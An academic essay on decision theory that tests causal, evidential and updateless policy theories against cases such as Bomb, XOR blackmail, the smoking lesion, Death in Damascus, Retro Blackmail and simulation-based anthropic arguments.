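William MacAskill (2019) presents a case with higher stakes, called Bomb, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs her $100. Taking the left-hand box is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to predict her choice. It put the bomb in the left-hand box if the simulation took the right-hand box, and left both boxes empty if the simulation took the left-hand one. She learns from a note that the predictor expected her to take the right-hand box. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion.

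MacAskill argues that FDT recommends the left-hand box and that this is plainly wrong, since she could pay $100 and live. What a causal policy theory recommends depends on when the predictor made the forecast. To work it out, suppose that the simulation showed how she would react to seeing the bomb, and that she takes the left-hand box for free if she sees no bomb. Let *L* be the loss from burning to death, in dollars, and *b* her prior probability that there is a bomb.

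| The predictor made the forecast | Expected loss if she goes left on seeing the bomb | Expected loss if she goes right on seeing the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| After the policy started | 10⁻²⁴ × *L* | Almost exactly $100 |
| Before the policy started | *b* × *L* | *b* × $100 |

If she fixes her policy first, a policy of going left almost always means that there is no bomb to see. Even if she values her life at $10 million, the expected loss from this policy is far less than a trillionth of a cent. Going right is better only if she values her life at more than about $10²⁶. So according to a theory that ignores what she has seen, she should take the left-hand box, even though she will burn.

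If the forecast came first, her policy can't have kept the bomb out of the box, so going right is better as long as she values her life at more than $100. An ur-prior gives this verdict for any *b* above zero. Barnett's rule also gives it, with *b* equal to one, because the predictor placed the bomb before her policy started, so she conditions on its placement.

MacAskill doesn't say whether the predictor died before the agent was born. If the predictor did, and the agent is human, PCDT recommends the right-hand box. The simulation may have worked just as she does, but she didn't get her way of making decisions from it, so it doesn't count as an earlier stage of her policy. If the agent is a machine and the predictor ran the machine's original code, PCDT recommends the left-hand box.

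An agent who is unsure whether her policy or the forecast came first should be much more cautious here than in Newcomb's problem, where a 0.1% chance that her policy came first was enough to justify one-boxing. Suppose she values her life at $10 million and thinks a bomb is 50% likely if the forecast came first. Going left is then better only if she is more than 99.99% sure that her policy came first. The causal theory therefore avoids MacAskill's objection in most realistic versions of the case, but not when she knows that her policy came first.

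### Only the actual world

Barnett thinks the biggest difficulty for ignoring observations is that it seems irrational in counterfactual mugging. The agent knows that the coin landed tails, yet she gives up money because of what would have happened in a world she knows is not hers. Barnett illustrates this objection with Gandalf's remark in Tolkien's *The Fellowship of the Ring* that people only have to decide how to use the time they have.

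A policy theorist can answer that the agent responds to the actual world, since she carries out her policy's instruction for tails. Barnett concedes that this is not enough, because the complaint is that she chose the policy by counting a million dollars she knows she won't receive. Barnett still accepts the verdict, but admits to having "no compelling argument" for paying in this case.

Barnett defends the rule indirectly, through Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent who ignores what she has observed can give reliable assurances, and in the desert this saves her life. A causal theorist may ask why assurances should matter to a theory of rational choice. Barnett replies that promising the reward and then paying it makes the agent's life go best, and that a PCDT agent can do both without a special power to bind herself.

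This defence works only when someone can detect the agent's policy. Barnett discusses another of Parfit's cases, in which an armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. The robber also has less reason to kill him as a witness, because an irrational man is unlikely to note the number of the getaway car. Barnett says that a policy theorist would take the drug, and would also decline to note the number if he survived without taking it. But Barnett stipulates that the robber can't predict people and that the drug is the only signal he can read. A sober man's policy of not noting the number would then have no effect on the robber, so PCDT seems to give the man no reason to let the robber escape.

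The hitchhiker also differs from the agent in counterfactual mugging in two ways. She is alive because of her policy, so she gains from it in the actual world. And the fact she ignores, that the stranger drove her home, is an effect of her policy, since the stranger would not have done so if she had been going to refuse to pay. The agent in counterfactual mugging ignores the result of a coin toss, which is not an effect of anyone's policy.

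A narrower rule would have the agent ignore only the observations her policy influenced. She would still pay the stranger, and she would still take one box after seeing the million if her policy came before the forecast. But she would condition on the coin and keep her $5, whether the psychologist tossed it before or after her policy started. The hitchhiker case gives no reason to prefer Barnett's broader rule to this one. But the narrower rule would not help in Bomb. If the policy came first, it influenced whether there was a bomb, so the agent would ignore the bomb and take the left-hand box.

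Gauthier's farmer example is a better argument for Barnett's broader rule. The farmer's neighbour will help him only if he is going to return the help even after bad luck. His luck, like the coin, doesn't depend on his policy. Under the narrower rule, he would condition on bad luck and refuse to return the help, so a neighbour who could tell this would not help him. Under Barnett's rule, he would return the help whether or not he had bad luck, and he could expect to do better than he would alone. If reliable assurances are worth having, this one seems to be too, and it requires him to ignore an outcome he did not influence.

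But Gauthier himself objects to keeping such a promise, because bad luck would leave the farmer worse off than if he had never made it. The same objection applies to the agent who pays the psychologist after the coin lands tails, so someone who isn't already willing to pay in counterfactual mugging could also reject the farmer's assurance.

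## Causal verdicts that survive at the level of policies

A theory that tells people to pay a psychologist after losing a coin toss can still keep some of CDT's verdicts. Some survive because the policy comes too late to matter, as when the agent takes both boxes in a Newcomb problem whose prediction was made before her birth, or defects against an independently built twin. Others survive even when the policy exists from the start and a predictor can read it. In some of these latter cases, ranking policies evidentially from the prior gives the same verdict as CDT, so the cases give no reason to prefer causal policy choice to evidential policy choice. The smoking lesion and its variants are supposed to provide such a reason.

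### A letter about termites

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail, after the logician's "exclusive or". An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. The letter explains all this, and the predictor never makes mistakes.

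Suppose the letter arrives. If she pays, there are no termites, and she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, there are termites, and she loses $1,000,000. Under EDT, she should therefore pay. Under CDT, she should refuse, because the house either already has termites or doesn't, and paying won't change that.

Evidential theorists have two standard ways of agreeing with CDT in awkward cases, and neither works here. The "tickle defence", which Ellery Eells developed, holds that an agent who knows her own desires learns nothing more from her act about what caused them. Under Richard Jeffrey's ratification test, an act must still look best on the supposition that the agent has settled on it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the evidential agent pays even if she has perfect self-knowledge and knows that she is going to pay. She refuses only if she gives paying a probability of zero, so that it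 is no longer an option under her theory.

Now let her choose a policy before any letter arrives, when she thinks termites are 1% likely. If her policy is to pay, the letter comes only when the house is sound. If her policy is to refuse, it comes only when the house is infested. The expected costs are:

Pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

Refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

Her policy doesn't cause termites and, before the letter arrives, isn't evidence about them either. Causal and evidential policy theorists therefore make the same calculation, and both refuse to pay. For any other termite probability *t*, a policy of paying still costs (1 − *t*) × $1,000 more on average than a policy of refusing.

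Barnett uses the case to show that EDT relies on the wrong kind of dependence, and later includes it among the cases that require a causal reading of Meacham's formula. The case is good evidence against EDT, but it doesn't require a causal reading of the formula if the initial credences leave out the letter. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski likewise concludes that XOR blackmail gives no reason to prefer CDT to EDT once both are updateless.

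A causal theorist can lose the right verdict if she intervenes on her policy but still conditions on having received the letter. Given the letter, a policy of paying means that she has no termites and a policy of refusing means that she has them, so she pays. Ordinary CDT avoids this because it considers only the effects of the act, which comes after the letter. A policy theorist has to avoid it by ignoring the letter. Barnett's rule requires this, as does the narrower rule of ignoring only what her policy influenced.

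The date of the forecast makes no difference. If the predictor made the forecast before her policy started, her policy doesn't affect when the letter comes, and a policy of paying costs her $1,000 whenever it does.

### Ten bets on baseball

Arntzenius's baseball case works the same way. An infallible predictor tells a bettor before each game whether she will win her bet. Over the ten games, the causal agent bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7 overall, while the evidential agent bets on the Red Sox and expects to lose $7.

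A policy for a single game specifies which team to bet on after hearing "you will win" and which after hearing "you will lose". Two of the four possible policies can make it impossible for the predictor to announce the truth. If the bettor would back the Red Sox on hearing that she will win and the Yankees on hearing that she will lose, either announcement would be false whenever the Yankees win. With the reverse policy, either would be false whenever the Red Sox win. Meacham excludes bettors whose dispositions make the case impossible, which leaves "always the Yankees" and "always the Red Sox". Causal policy choice selects "always the Yankees", because the Yankees are far more likely to win.

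Before the announcement, neither policy is evidence about who will win the game, so an evidential agent who chooses a policy then also backs the Yankees. The announcement misleads an evidential agent because it depends on both her bet and the result. Once she hears "you will win", backing the Red Sox becomes evidence that the Red Sox will win. The table shows how each way of choosing handles the two cases, assuming the policy exists before the forecast.

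| What the agent ranks | Link to outcomes | Does she condition on the letter or announcement? | Termite letter | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts (CDT) | Causal | Yes | Refuse | Yankees |
| Acts (EDT) | Evidential | Yes | Pay | Red Sox |
| Policies | Causal | Yes | Pay | Red Sox |
| Policies | Causal | No | Refuse | Yankees |
| Policies | Evidential | No | Refuse | Yankees |

### The smoking lesion

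In the smoking lesion problem, the correlation between the agent's choice and what she cares about exists before she observes anything. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and causes fatal lung cancer in 99% of those who have it. Only 1% of people without it get the cancer, and smoking doesn't cause it. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

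In the simplest version, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Under EDT, the calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem. Refraining is worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so she refrains. Under CDT, smoking is worth $1,000 more whatever the probability of cancer, so she smokes.

An agent who ranks policies by their effects also smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal agent two binding commitments, one to take a single box before the predictor makes its forecast, and one to give up smoking before the cancer spreads. She would accept only the first, because only the first improves her prospects. Her policy affects the forecast, but it doesn't affect the lesion, which is one of its causes. She can therefore take one box and smoke, although Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued that no rational agent could consistently do both.

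Evidential policy choice doesn't give this result. If most people whose policy is to smoke have the lesion, then a policy of smoking is evidence of having it, even for someone who has observed nothing, so she chooses not to smoke. This is Barnett's reason for ranking policies by their effects instead of treating them as evidence.

The argument depends on the case, and many people think the case is confused. If the agent belongs to a population of evidential agents who all know the facts, none of them smokes, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the correlation can return only if she lives among people who decide differently from her and doesn't know that they do. She must also be unaware of her own desires. Otherwise the tickle defence applies, because once she has noticed how much she wants a cigarette, she learns nothing more about the lesion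 by lighting one. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the problem. Their objections to the original story are fair, but a better story might still show the same thing.

### Robots that don't know what they like

In Demski's attempt at that better story, a factory has made equal numbers of two types of robot. One type, the smoke-lovers, gains 10 units of utility from smoking, and the other loses 1 because of the expense. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. Being destroyed has a utility of −100 for every robot.

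| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover refrains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot refrains | −100 | 0 |

The robots know all this but don't know which type they are. Each robot has one module that holds its beliefs and another that makes its decisions. The decision module uses the robot's utilities to calculate the value of each act, but the belief module has no access to those utilities and can't observe the calculation, so the tickle defence doesn't apply. Each robot also experiments, smoking with some tiny probability ε even when it would rather not.

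A causal smoke-lover gives itself a 50% chance of being on the list whether or not it smokes. Smoking is worth ½ × (−90) + ½ × 10 = −40, and refraining is worth −50, so it smokes.

Evidential smoke-lovers can't all settle on one act. If they smoked only by experiment, as the other robots do, smoking would reveal nothing about a robot's type, and they would start smoking for the 10 units. But if they always smoked, then smoking would almost guarantee that a robot was on the list and refraining would almost guarantee that it wasn't, so they would stop. The equilibrium is in between. Let smoke-lovers smoke *k* times as often as the experimental rate, that is, with probability *k*ε, while the others smoke with probability ε. Because the two types are equally common, the chance that a robot is a smoke-lover, given that it smokes, is

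*k*ε / (*k*ε + ε) = *k* / (*k* + 1)

Since hardly any robot smokes, refraining reveals almost nothing, and the chance given that a robot refrains stays at about ½. A smoke-lover's two values are then

Smoke: 10 − 100 × *k* / (*k* + 1)

Refrain: −100 × ½ = −50

These are equal when *k* / (*k* + 1) = 0.6, so *k* = 1.5. If robots experiment 1% of the time, evidential smoke-lovers smoke only 1.5% of the time, so they give up nearly all the pleasure of smoking without improving their chances of survival. The other robots prefer not to smoke, since smoking would be worth −61 to them.

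A commenter on Demski's post worked out the general case and checked it with a simulation. The equilibrium stays close to the experimental rate when fewer than 90% of robots are smoke-lovers. Above that share, refraining is also strong evidence of being on the list, and smoke-lovers smoke more often. By the commenter's formula, they smoke about 53% of the time when they make up 95% of the population.

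Choosing from a more ignorant prior doesn't help the evidential robot, because its mistake doesn't come from conditioning on an observation. In XOR blackmail, termites and policy are independent until the agent conditions on the letter, which depends on both. In the robot's case, its type influences whether it smokes, so the two are correlated even in its earliest prior.

Smoke-lovers would still have a reason to refrain if the robot's policy could depend on its tastes, as Meacham's strategies can because his decision problems include the agent's utilities. Suppose that all robots followed the strategy "smoke if you like it, otherwise refrain", apart from rare experiments. A robot that acted in accordance with "never smoke" would then almost certainly not be a smoke-lover. By a smoke-lover's utilities, "never smoke" would therefore have an evidential value close to 0, while "smoke if you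 like it" would have a value of ½ × (−90) + ½ × 0 = −45.

### The same robots with other payoffs

Another commenter replied that ignorance of one's own utilities can be just as much of a problem for CDT. Suppose the robots no longer care about being destroyed. Smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter then destroys, but −90 to one that survives, because the survivor becomes terribly sick. The other robots value smoking at −100 whether or not they are destroyed, and refraining is worth 0 to every robot. The hunter still destroys exactly the smoke-lovers.

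A causal smoke-lover that is 50% sure of its type values smoking at ½ × 10 + ½ × (−90) = −40, so it refrains. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly on the list, and smoking is worth about 10. In fact every smoke-lover is on the list, so the evidential robot gets 10 and the causal robot gets 0.

A third commenter defended the causal verdict with a different story. An enchanted sword rewards good people who wield it and afflicts evil people with a lifelong itch. Someone who is good, but thinks there is only an even chance that she is, should leave the sword alone. She might notice a warm feeling when she imagines wielding it and infer that she is good, but the robots have no such extra evidence. The defence shows persuasively that the causal robot makes a sensible bet given what it believes, but the evidential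 robot still gets more by treating its own choice as the missing evidence. In response, Demski wanted a theory that uses the information in the choice without treating the choice as a way to control one's type.

According to the commenter who reversed the payoffs, the problem in both versions is that a smoke-lover considers the possibility that it isn't a smoke-lover but values that possibility by a smoke-lover's utilities. If each robot instead valued each possibility by the utilities it would have there, the two types would do the same calculation and act alike, so their acts would reveal nothing about their type. In Demski's version, smoking would be worth −45.5 and refraining −50, so all the robots would smoke. With the reversed payoffs, smoking would be worth −45 and refraining 0, so none would. CDT and EDT would agree in both cases, but the drawback is that the robots would act on an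 average of two sets of tastes.

Demski calls the robots a bad design and doesn't claim to have a better example. Perhaps the remedy is to avoid this kind of self-ignorance instead of adopting CDT. But people are partly ignorant of their own values too, and Demski suggests why causal reasoning might suit them. If an agent could condition on everything that goes into her decision, she would learn nothing more about its causes from her act, and CDT and EDT would agree. When she can't, CDT ignores the correlations that this missing knowledge would have made irrelevant. For policies, this gives CDT a smaller advantage than the smoking lesion seemed to offer, one that matters for agents whose policies reveal something about them that they could not otherwise find out.

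### When the lesion helps to make the policy

Even this advantage is less secure on the policy-variable reading because, as Barnett worries, the lesion might count as part of the policy. On that view, a robot's policy would be its original source code, which presumably includes its utilities, and those determine whether it is on the hunter's list.

Suppose we set a smoke-lover's POLICY variable to "refrain". We could suppose that the robot's code contains the same utilities but handles them differently. The robot is then still a smoke-lover, the hunter's list stays the same, and a policy of smoking is better by 10. Or we could suppose that the code contains different utilities, so that the robot doesn't want to smoke and is off the list. Judged by the robot's actual utilities, a policy of refraining is then worth 0 and a policy of smoking −90, so PCDT would tell it to refrain, contrary to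 the causal verdict.

Barnett can reply that a policy, by definition, covers only how the agent gets from a decision problem to an act, with her credences and utilities held fixed, which would rule out the second supposition. But POLICY is also supposed to represent a physical thing that predictors can examine, and the part of a brain or program responsible for choosing may not be separate from the part responsible for wanting. Excluding the agent's tastes would also mean that PCDT would recommend taking both boxes if Newcomb's predictor relied only on how much she likes money.

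The accordance and binding readings don't have this problem. Refraining from a cigarette doesn't change the agent's tastes, and neither does committing herself to refrain. So in the lesion case, the causal verdict is more secure on these two readings, which give the policy a less ambitious role.

### An appointment with Death

In Death in Damascus, whichever city the man chooses, CDT gives him a reason to choose the other, so the case tests whether policies can fix a causal verdict. Meacham calls this problem decision instability and says that his cohesive rules avoid it.

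*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) gives an asymmetric version in which staying in Damascus is worth 0 if Death is there and 10 if Death is in Aleppo. Suppose also that the man is already in Damascus, that travelling to Aleppo lowers his payoff by 1, and that Death's forecast is 99% reliable. If *d* is his credence that Death will be in Damascus, staying has an expected value of 10 × (1 − *d*) and leaving has an expected value of 10 × *d* − 1.

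If he expects to stay, *d* is 0.99, so staying is worth 0.1 and leaving 8.9. If he expects to leave, *d* is 0.01, so staying is worth 9.9 and leaving −0.9. Under CDT, expecting to choose either option therefore makes the other look better. Gibbard and Harper thought this unsurprising in so strange a case, and Meacham agrees that it may be harmless, since the man will still end up in one city or the other. Paul Weirich and Reed Richter objected that a rational person should be able to know what he will do before he does it.

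On the binding and policy-variable readings, the result for policies depends on the date of the forecast.

| Death made the forecast | Policy of staying | Policy of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| After the policy started | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Before the policy started | 10 × (1 − *d*) | 10 × *d* − 1 |

Meacham's claim is correct if the policy came first. Death will then probably be wherever the policy sends the man, so he should stay and avoid the journey. Expecting to stay gives him no reason to change his mind.

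If the forecast came first, leaving is better whenever *d* is above 0.55. Meacham's original formula takes *d* from the man's initial credences and doesn't revise it while he deliberates. Suppose it is 0.6. Leaving is worth 5 and staying 4, so the rule recommends going to Aleppo. But from this recommendation he can infer that Death is very probably waiting there, and that he would do much better to stay. The rule is stable only because it doesn't re-rank his strategies in light of this inference.

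Giving him initial credences that already take account of his own choice doesn't help either. If he were certain from the start that he would make one choice, the rule would recommend the other. The two policies tie only if he is about 45% confident that he will leave, which makes *d* equal to 0.55. He then can't know in advance what he will do, which is what Weirich and Richter objected to. On the accordance reading, he is in this position whenever Death made the forecast. The evidential version of the cohesive rule recommends staying in every case, so Meacham's claim holds without qualification only for that version.

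The cohesive rule does better in Richter's version with repeated steps. The man starts in the desert halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours left before nightfall. If he is still outside at dark, jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death in a city. Under CDT, he sets out for one city, becomes more confident that Death is there, turns back towards the other, and repeats this until he has only just enough time to reach the nearer one. He wastes four hours this way, even though he can foresee that he will.

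A comprehensive strategy covers all his steps together. One such strategy is to wander for four hours and then enter Aleppo, and another is to walk straight there. Both end in the same city, so if Death's forecast concerns only where he ends up, he is equally likely to survive under either, and the direct walk spares him four hours of thirst. This holds on all three readings, whether Death made the forecast before or after the policy started. As in Satan's Apple, the causal agent gains by evaluating a whole sequence of acts at once, and he needs no influence over a predictor to gain this way.

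To make sure that the man's confidence shifts as he walks, Meacham supposes that after each step the man may stumble another step in a random direction. This complicates the verdict. If Death foresaw the stumbles, a stumble towards Aleppo is some evidence that Death is there. If the forecast also came before the policy, the best strategy may tell the man to turn round after such a stumble. His deliberate steps still give him no reason to turn, because the strategy already includes them.

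## Whether ordinary causal decision theory can reach the same policies

A causal theorist who likes the verdicts of updateless CDT may hope to reach them without giving up CDT. One way is to let the causal agent modify herself before the predictor examines her. Another is to keep her decision theory but change her beliefs, so that she takes seriously the possibility that she is a simulation run by the predictor.

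### The successor a causal agent would build

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask whether an AI system that can rewrite its own code would correct a bad decision theory by itself. In their example, an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of herself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent can rewrite herself at time 1, someone copies her at time 2, both versions can rewrite themselves at time 3, and they play at time 4.

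At time 1, she foresees that she will get 1 if she stays a causal agent, because there will be two defectors, and 2 if she turns herself into a cooperator, because there will be two cooperators. Under CDT, she should therefore stop using CDT. But if she hasn't changed herself by time 3, she should stay as she is under CDT, because changing herself would no longer change the copy.

Her values are the same at both times, but by time 3 her choice can affect less of the world. A causal agent who foresees this will want to prevent it, so she will build a successor that makes all its later choices by the causal effects they would have had if she had made them at the time of the rewrite. Writers on AI safety forums call this successor "son-of-CDT".

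To see how it differs from updateless CDT, suppose the agent again comes into existence on Monday and chooses between the boxes on Friday, and that she rewrites herself on Wednesday. The predictor examines her and makes its forecast on one of three other days. The table uses the binding or policy-variable reading of updateless CDT, with a policy that starts on Monday.

| Day of the forecast | Ordinary CDT | Successor built on Wednesday | Updateless CDT |
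|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Tuesday | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Thursday | Both boxes | One box | One box |

The successor's policy differs from updateless CDT's only in how it responds to Tuesday's forecast. By Wednesday, the agent can no longer influence that forecast, so she instructs her successor to take the extra $1,000. The difference is smaller if she rewrites herself earlier, and there is none if she does so the moment she exists. Demski defines updateless CDT roughly as the result of that immediate rewrite.

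The dates matter only because they usually determine whether the forecast depends on the rewriting. If the predictor scans her on Tuesday and uses that scan to make its forecast on Thursday, her successor still takes both boxes, even if the scan lets the predictor foresee that she will rewrite herself.

She will build this hybrid only if she is free to write whatever decision rule she likes. Suppose instead that she can only remain a causal agent or become someone who always takes one box, and that she expects to face two problems, one with a Tuesday forecast and one with a Thursday forecast. Becoming a one-boxer costs her $1,000 in the first and gains her $979,000 in the second. She should make the change, although she will think her new theory is wrong about the first problem.

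The successor also inherits what she knows on Wednesday. Suppose the psychologist in counterfactual mugging tosses his coin on Tuesday and makes his prediction on Thursday. If she hasn't heard the result by Wednesday, she gives heads and tails equal credence and instructs her successor to pay the $5 on tails, because that instruction has an expected value of $499,997.50. If she knows that the coin landed tails, she instructs her successor to refuse. Under Barnett's rule, she pays in both cases, because the toss came after her policy started.

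### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a successor that does badly only in problems that began before it existed is still a concern, because anyone who has the agent's original source code can put the agent in such a problem whenever they like.

They begin with a simpler version of the virus blackmail case that Barnett discusses, in which the agent cannot alter herself. The virus would cost her and the researcher $150 million each, and she can stop it by paying $100 million. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so a causal agent pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent who ranks policies by their effects refuses to pay, so the researcher doesn't release it.

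The full case, Retro Blackmail, is the one in which he already has her *original* code when she gets the chance to make herself unable to pay. Barnett, with sums of $150 and $100, works out what CDT recommends. Let *p* now be her credence that he will release the virus, which CDT holds fixed:

Alter herself: −$150 × *p*

Stay as she is: −$100 × *p*

For any *p* above zero, she does better by staying as she is. *p* should be high, since the researcher can tell from her code that she will decline the alteration and then pay. Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent who was certain of being blackmailed would even give up $49 million, in their original units, to avoid the alteration, because she would still be $1 million better off than if she lost $150 million to the virus.

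Offering her the alteration earlier, before the researcher has taken anything, doesn't help either. She reasons that future blackmailers will consult an instance of her that runs on the original code, and that its choices are independent of hers. If that instance would accept the alteration, she is safe whatever she does. If it would decline, she will be blackmailed anyway and had better be able to pay. So a causal agent declines the alteration and remains vulnerable to blackmail, however early she gets the offer.

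Soares and Fallenstein claim that choosing policies causally doesn't fix it either. They conclude that the agent needs something like FDT. Barnett's reply, as we saw, is that her policy *is* the original code. Barnett also finds their position incoherent, because they assume that the original code will reflect her decision and yet deny that choosing a policy has any influence there. On Barnett's account, the causal graph is the one for Newcomb's problem, with the copy in place of the prediction and the blackmailer in place of the opaque box. A policy of refusing then costs nothing and a policy of paying costs $100. (An agent with a policy of refusing hardly needs the alteration, since she wouldn't pay in any case.)

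Each side seems right about a different theory. If updateless CDT means following the policy that a causal agent would choose at the first moment of her existence, Soares and Fallenstein are right, because her code was written before that moment. Barnett is right if the policy is the code, but then no causal agent can turn herself into a follower of Barnett's theory, because she would have to rewrite herself before she first ran.

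Soares and Fallenstein point out that causal decision theory favours *building* agents that refuse blackmail, because the programmer's choice of code affects what the blackmailer later reads. The programmer can therefore use causal reasoning to reach a policy that the finished agent can't reach by the same reasoning.

### A chance of being the simulation

The other route requires no rewriting. Neal argued that a causal agent should take one box if the predictor might be simulating her and she can't tell whether she is the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigate how far this argument extends. If the agent thinks it equally likely that she is the simulation and that she is the real participant, one-boxing is better by

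0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

With a less accurate predictor, it is harder to say what her credence should be. Suppose the predictor is right 75% of the time because it tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box with a 50% chance. On tails, it simulates her and fills the box if and only if the simulation takes one box. Counting the simulation, there is one instance of her on heads and two on tails.

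"Halfers" say that she would have faced the boxes however the coin landed, so facing them tells her nothing about the coin. They give tails a probability of ½ and split that equally between the two tails positions, so the chance that she is the simulation is ¼. "Thirders" treat all three positions as equally likely, so they put that chance at ⅓. Both views recommend the same choice with the usual prizes, but different choices if we raise the small prize to $400,000.

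| Method | Advantage of one box, small prize $1,000 | Advantage of one box, small prize $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, halfer | $249,250 | −$50,000 |
| CDT, thirder | $332,667 | $66,667 |
| Comparing policies in advance | $499,000 | $100,000 |

The thirder agrees with the advance comparison about which choice is better in both columns, and the halfer doesn't. Cooper and colleagues credit Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein with a general result of this kind. When only exact copies of the agent respond to her choice, CDT combined with a generalized form of thirding always endorses the policy that is best in advance.

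By the same reasoning, an agent can update on her evidence and still pay in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, the psychologist predicts her choice by simulating her as she would be after seeing tails. When she sees tails, she may be the real agent in a world where the coin landed tails, or the simulation in a world where it landed heads. A thirder gives each possibility a credence of ½. If she cares about the real agent's money in both cases, paying is worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $5 = $499,997.50. She has used all her evidence and gets the same figure as Barnett's agent, who ignores how the coin landed.

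### When the right beliefs are available

Most predictors and lookalikes don't run copies of anyone, but Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps an agent should treat something as a copy if it is certain to act exactly as she does. They then consider things whose behaviour depends on hers in more complicated ways.

In this setting, a policy assigns a probability to each act. CDT endorses a policy if an agent who expects to follow it at every other point can't do better by choosing some other act now. The best policy in advance is the one with the highest expected utility *conditional* on the agent following it.

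Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug to wipe her memory in between, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate on each awakening with probability

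F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

Theodora would behave exactly this way if, on each awakening, she simulated Dorothea three times and followed the majority with probability 5/6. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's credence that she is a simulation is 6/7. If she is a simulation, cooperating might tip the majority. If she is real, she loses 2 by cooperating.

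CDT then endorses three policies: always defecting, with a value in advance of about 2.08; cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, with a value of about 1.68; and cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, with a value of about 2.19. The third is the best policy available to her, and the second is the worst. An agent who expects to follow the worst policy has no reason to depart from it, because cooperating and defecting then look equally good to her.

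This follows from a theorem that covers all such cases. With suitable beliefs about who she might be, CDT endorses a policy π exactly when

∂E[u | π] / ∂π(*a*) ≤ 0 for every act *a*

In words, as she shifts probability towards any act, the initial rate of change in the policy's value in advance must not be positive. The best policy always passes this test, but so can a policy that is only better than similar policies, or even one that is worse than all similar policies. CDT therefore always permits the best policy but does not always require it.

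How much the theorem covers depends on the function that links the agent's policy to the behaviour of other things. If the function is a polynomial with no negative coefficients, some fixed number of simulations reproduces it exactly. If it is only continuous, simulations can approximate it as closely as we like, and some sequence of policies that CDT endorses in the approximations approaches the best policies in the real problem. If it is differentiable, Cooper and colleagues can avoid simulations by weighting the agent's credence that she is some other thing by how strongly that thing responds to small changes in her policy. In a second version of the twins' story, which no finite number of simulations reproduces, Dorothea can assign a credence of 5/6 to being Theodora. CDT then recommends that she cooperate with certainty, which is the best policy.

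If we model Theodora as running a fourth simulation on each awakening and ignoring its result, her behaviour is the same and CDT endorses the same policies, but Dorothea's credence that she is a simulation rises from 6/7 to 8/9. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that many sets of beliefs will do, and say they want beliefs that justify good policies. But nothing in Dorothea's evidence favours one of these numbers over another, so her credences look more like a device for getting the right answer than an opinion about where she is.

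### Where the method fails

If the function can jump, even this freedom isn't always enough. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with a discontinuous function, CDT doesn't endorse the best policy under any beliefs that meet two modest conditions:

- If there may be an exact copy of the agent, she gives some credence to being it, and thinks that choosing an act would make the copy more likely to perform it.
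- She gives no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of arising.

A variant of Newcomb's problem shows how CDT can depart from the best policy. Two predictors each vote on whether to fill the opaque box, and one vote is enough to fill it. Each votes to fill it only if the agent is *certain* to take one box, so the best policy is to be certain, which gets her the $1 million. Suppose she expects to follow this policy but thinks she might be one of the predictors, and considers taking both boxes instead. If she is a predictor, changing her vote does no harm, because the other predictor still votes to fill the box. If she is the real participant, she gains $1,000. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes as long as she gives any credence to being the real participant.

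The trouble disappears if the predictors respond smoothly to the participant's probability of one-boxing. Suppose each independently votes to fill the box with that probability. The best policy is then to take both boxes one time in 2,000, and a thirder who uses CDT endorses it. She thinks she is equally likely to be the first predictor, the second predictor or the real participant. As either predictor, she has a 1/2,000 chance of casting the deciding vote, so one-boxing is worth $500. Together, the two $500 gains balance the $1,000 that one-boxing costs her as the participant.

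The theorems also assume that choices made at different times are independent once the policies are given, so that Theodora's first choice provides no further evidence about her second. Cooper and colleagues show that the theorems need this assumption too. Their version of CDT also works badly for agents who can't randomize.

Even where the theorems hold, they don't give the causal agent exactly the same policies as updateless CDT. Cooper and colleagues note that defining the best policy causally can give a different answer from their evidential definition. If the predictor makes its forecast at the agent's birth from her DNA, taking one box is best by their definition, but a causal agent who chooses her policy at any later time still takes both.

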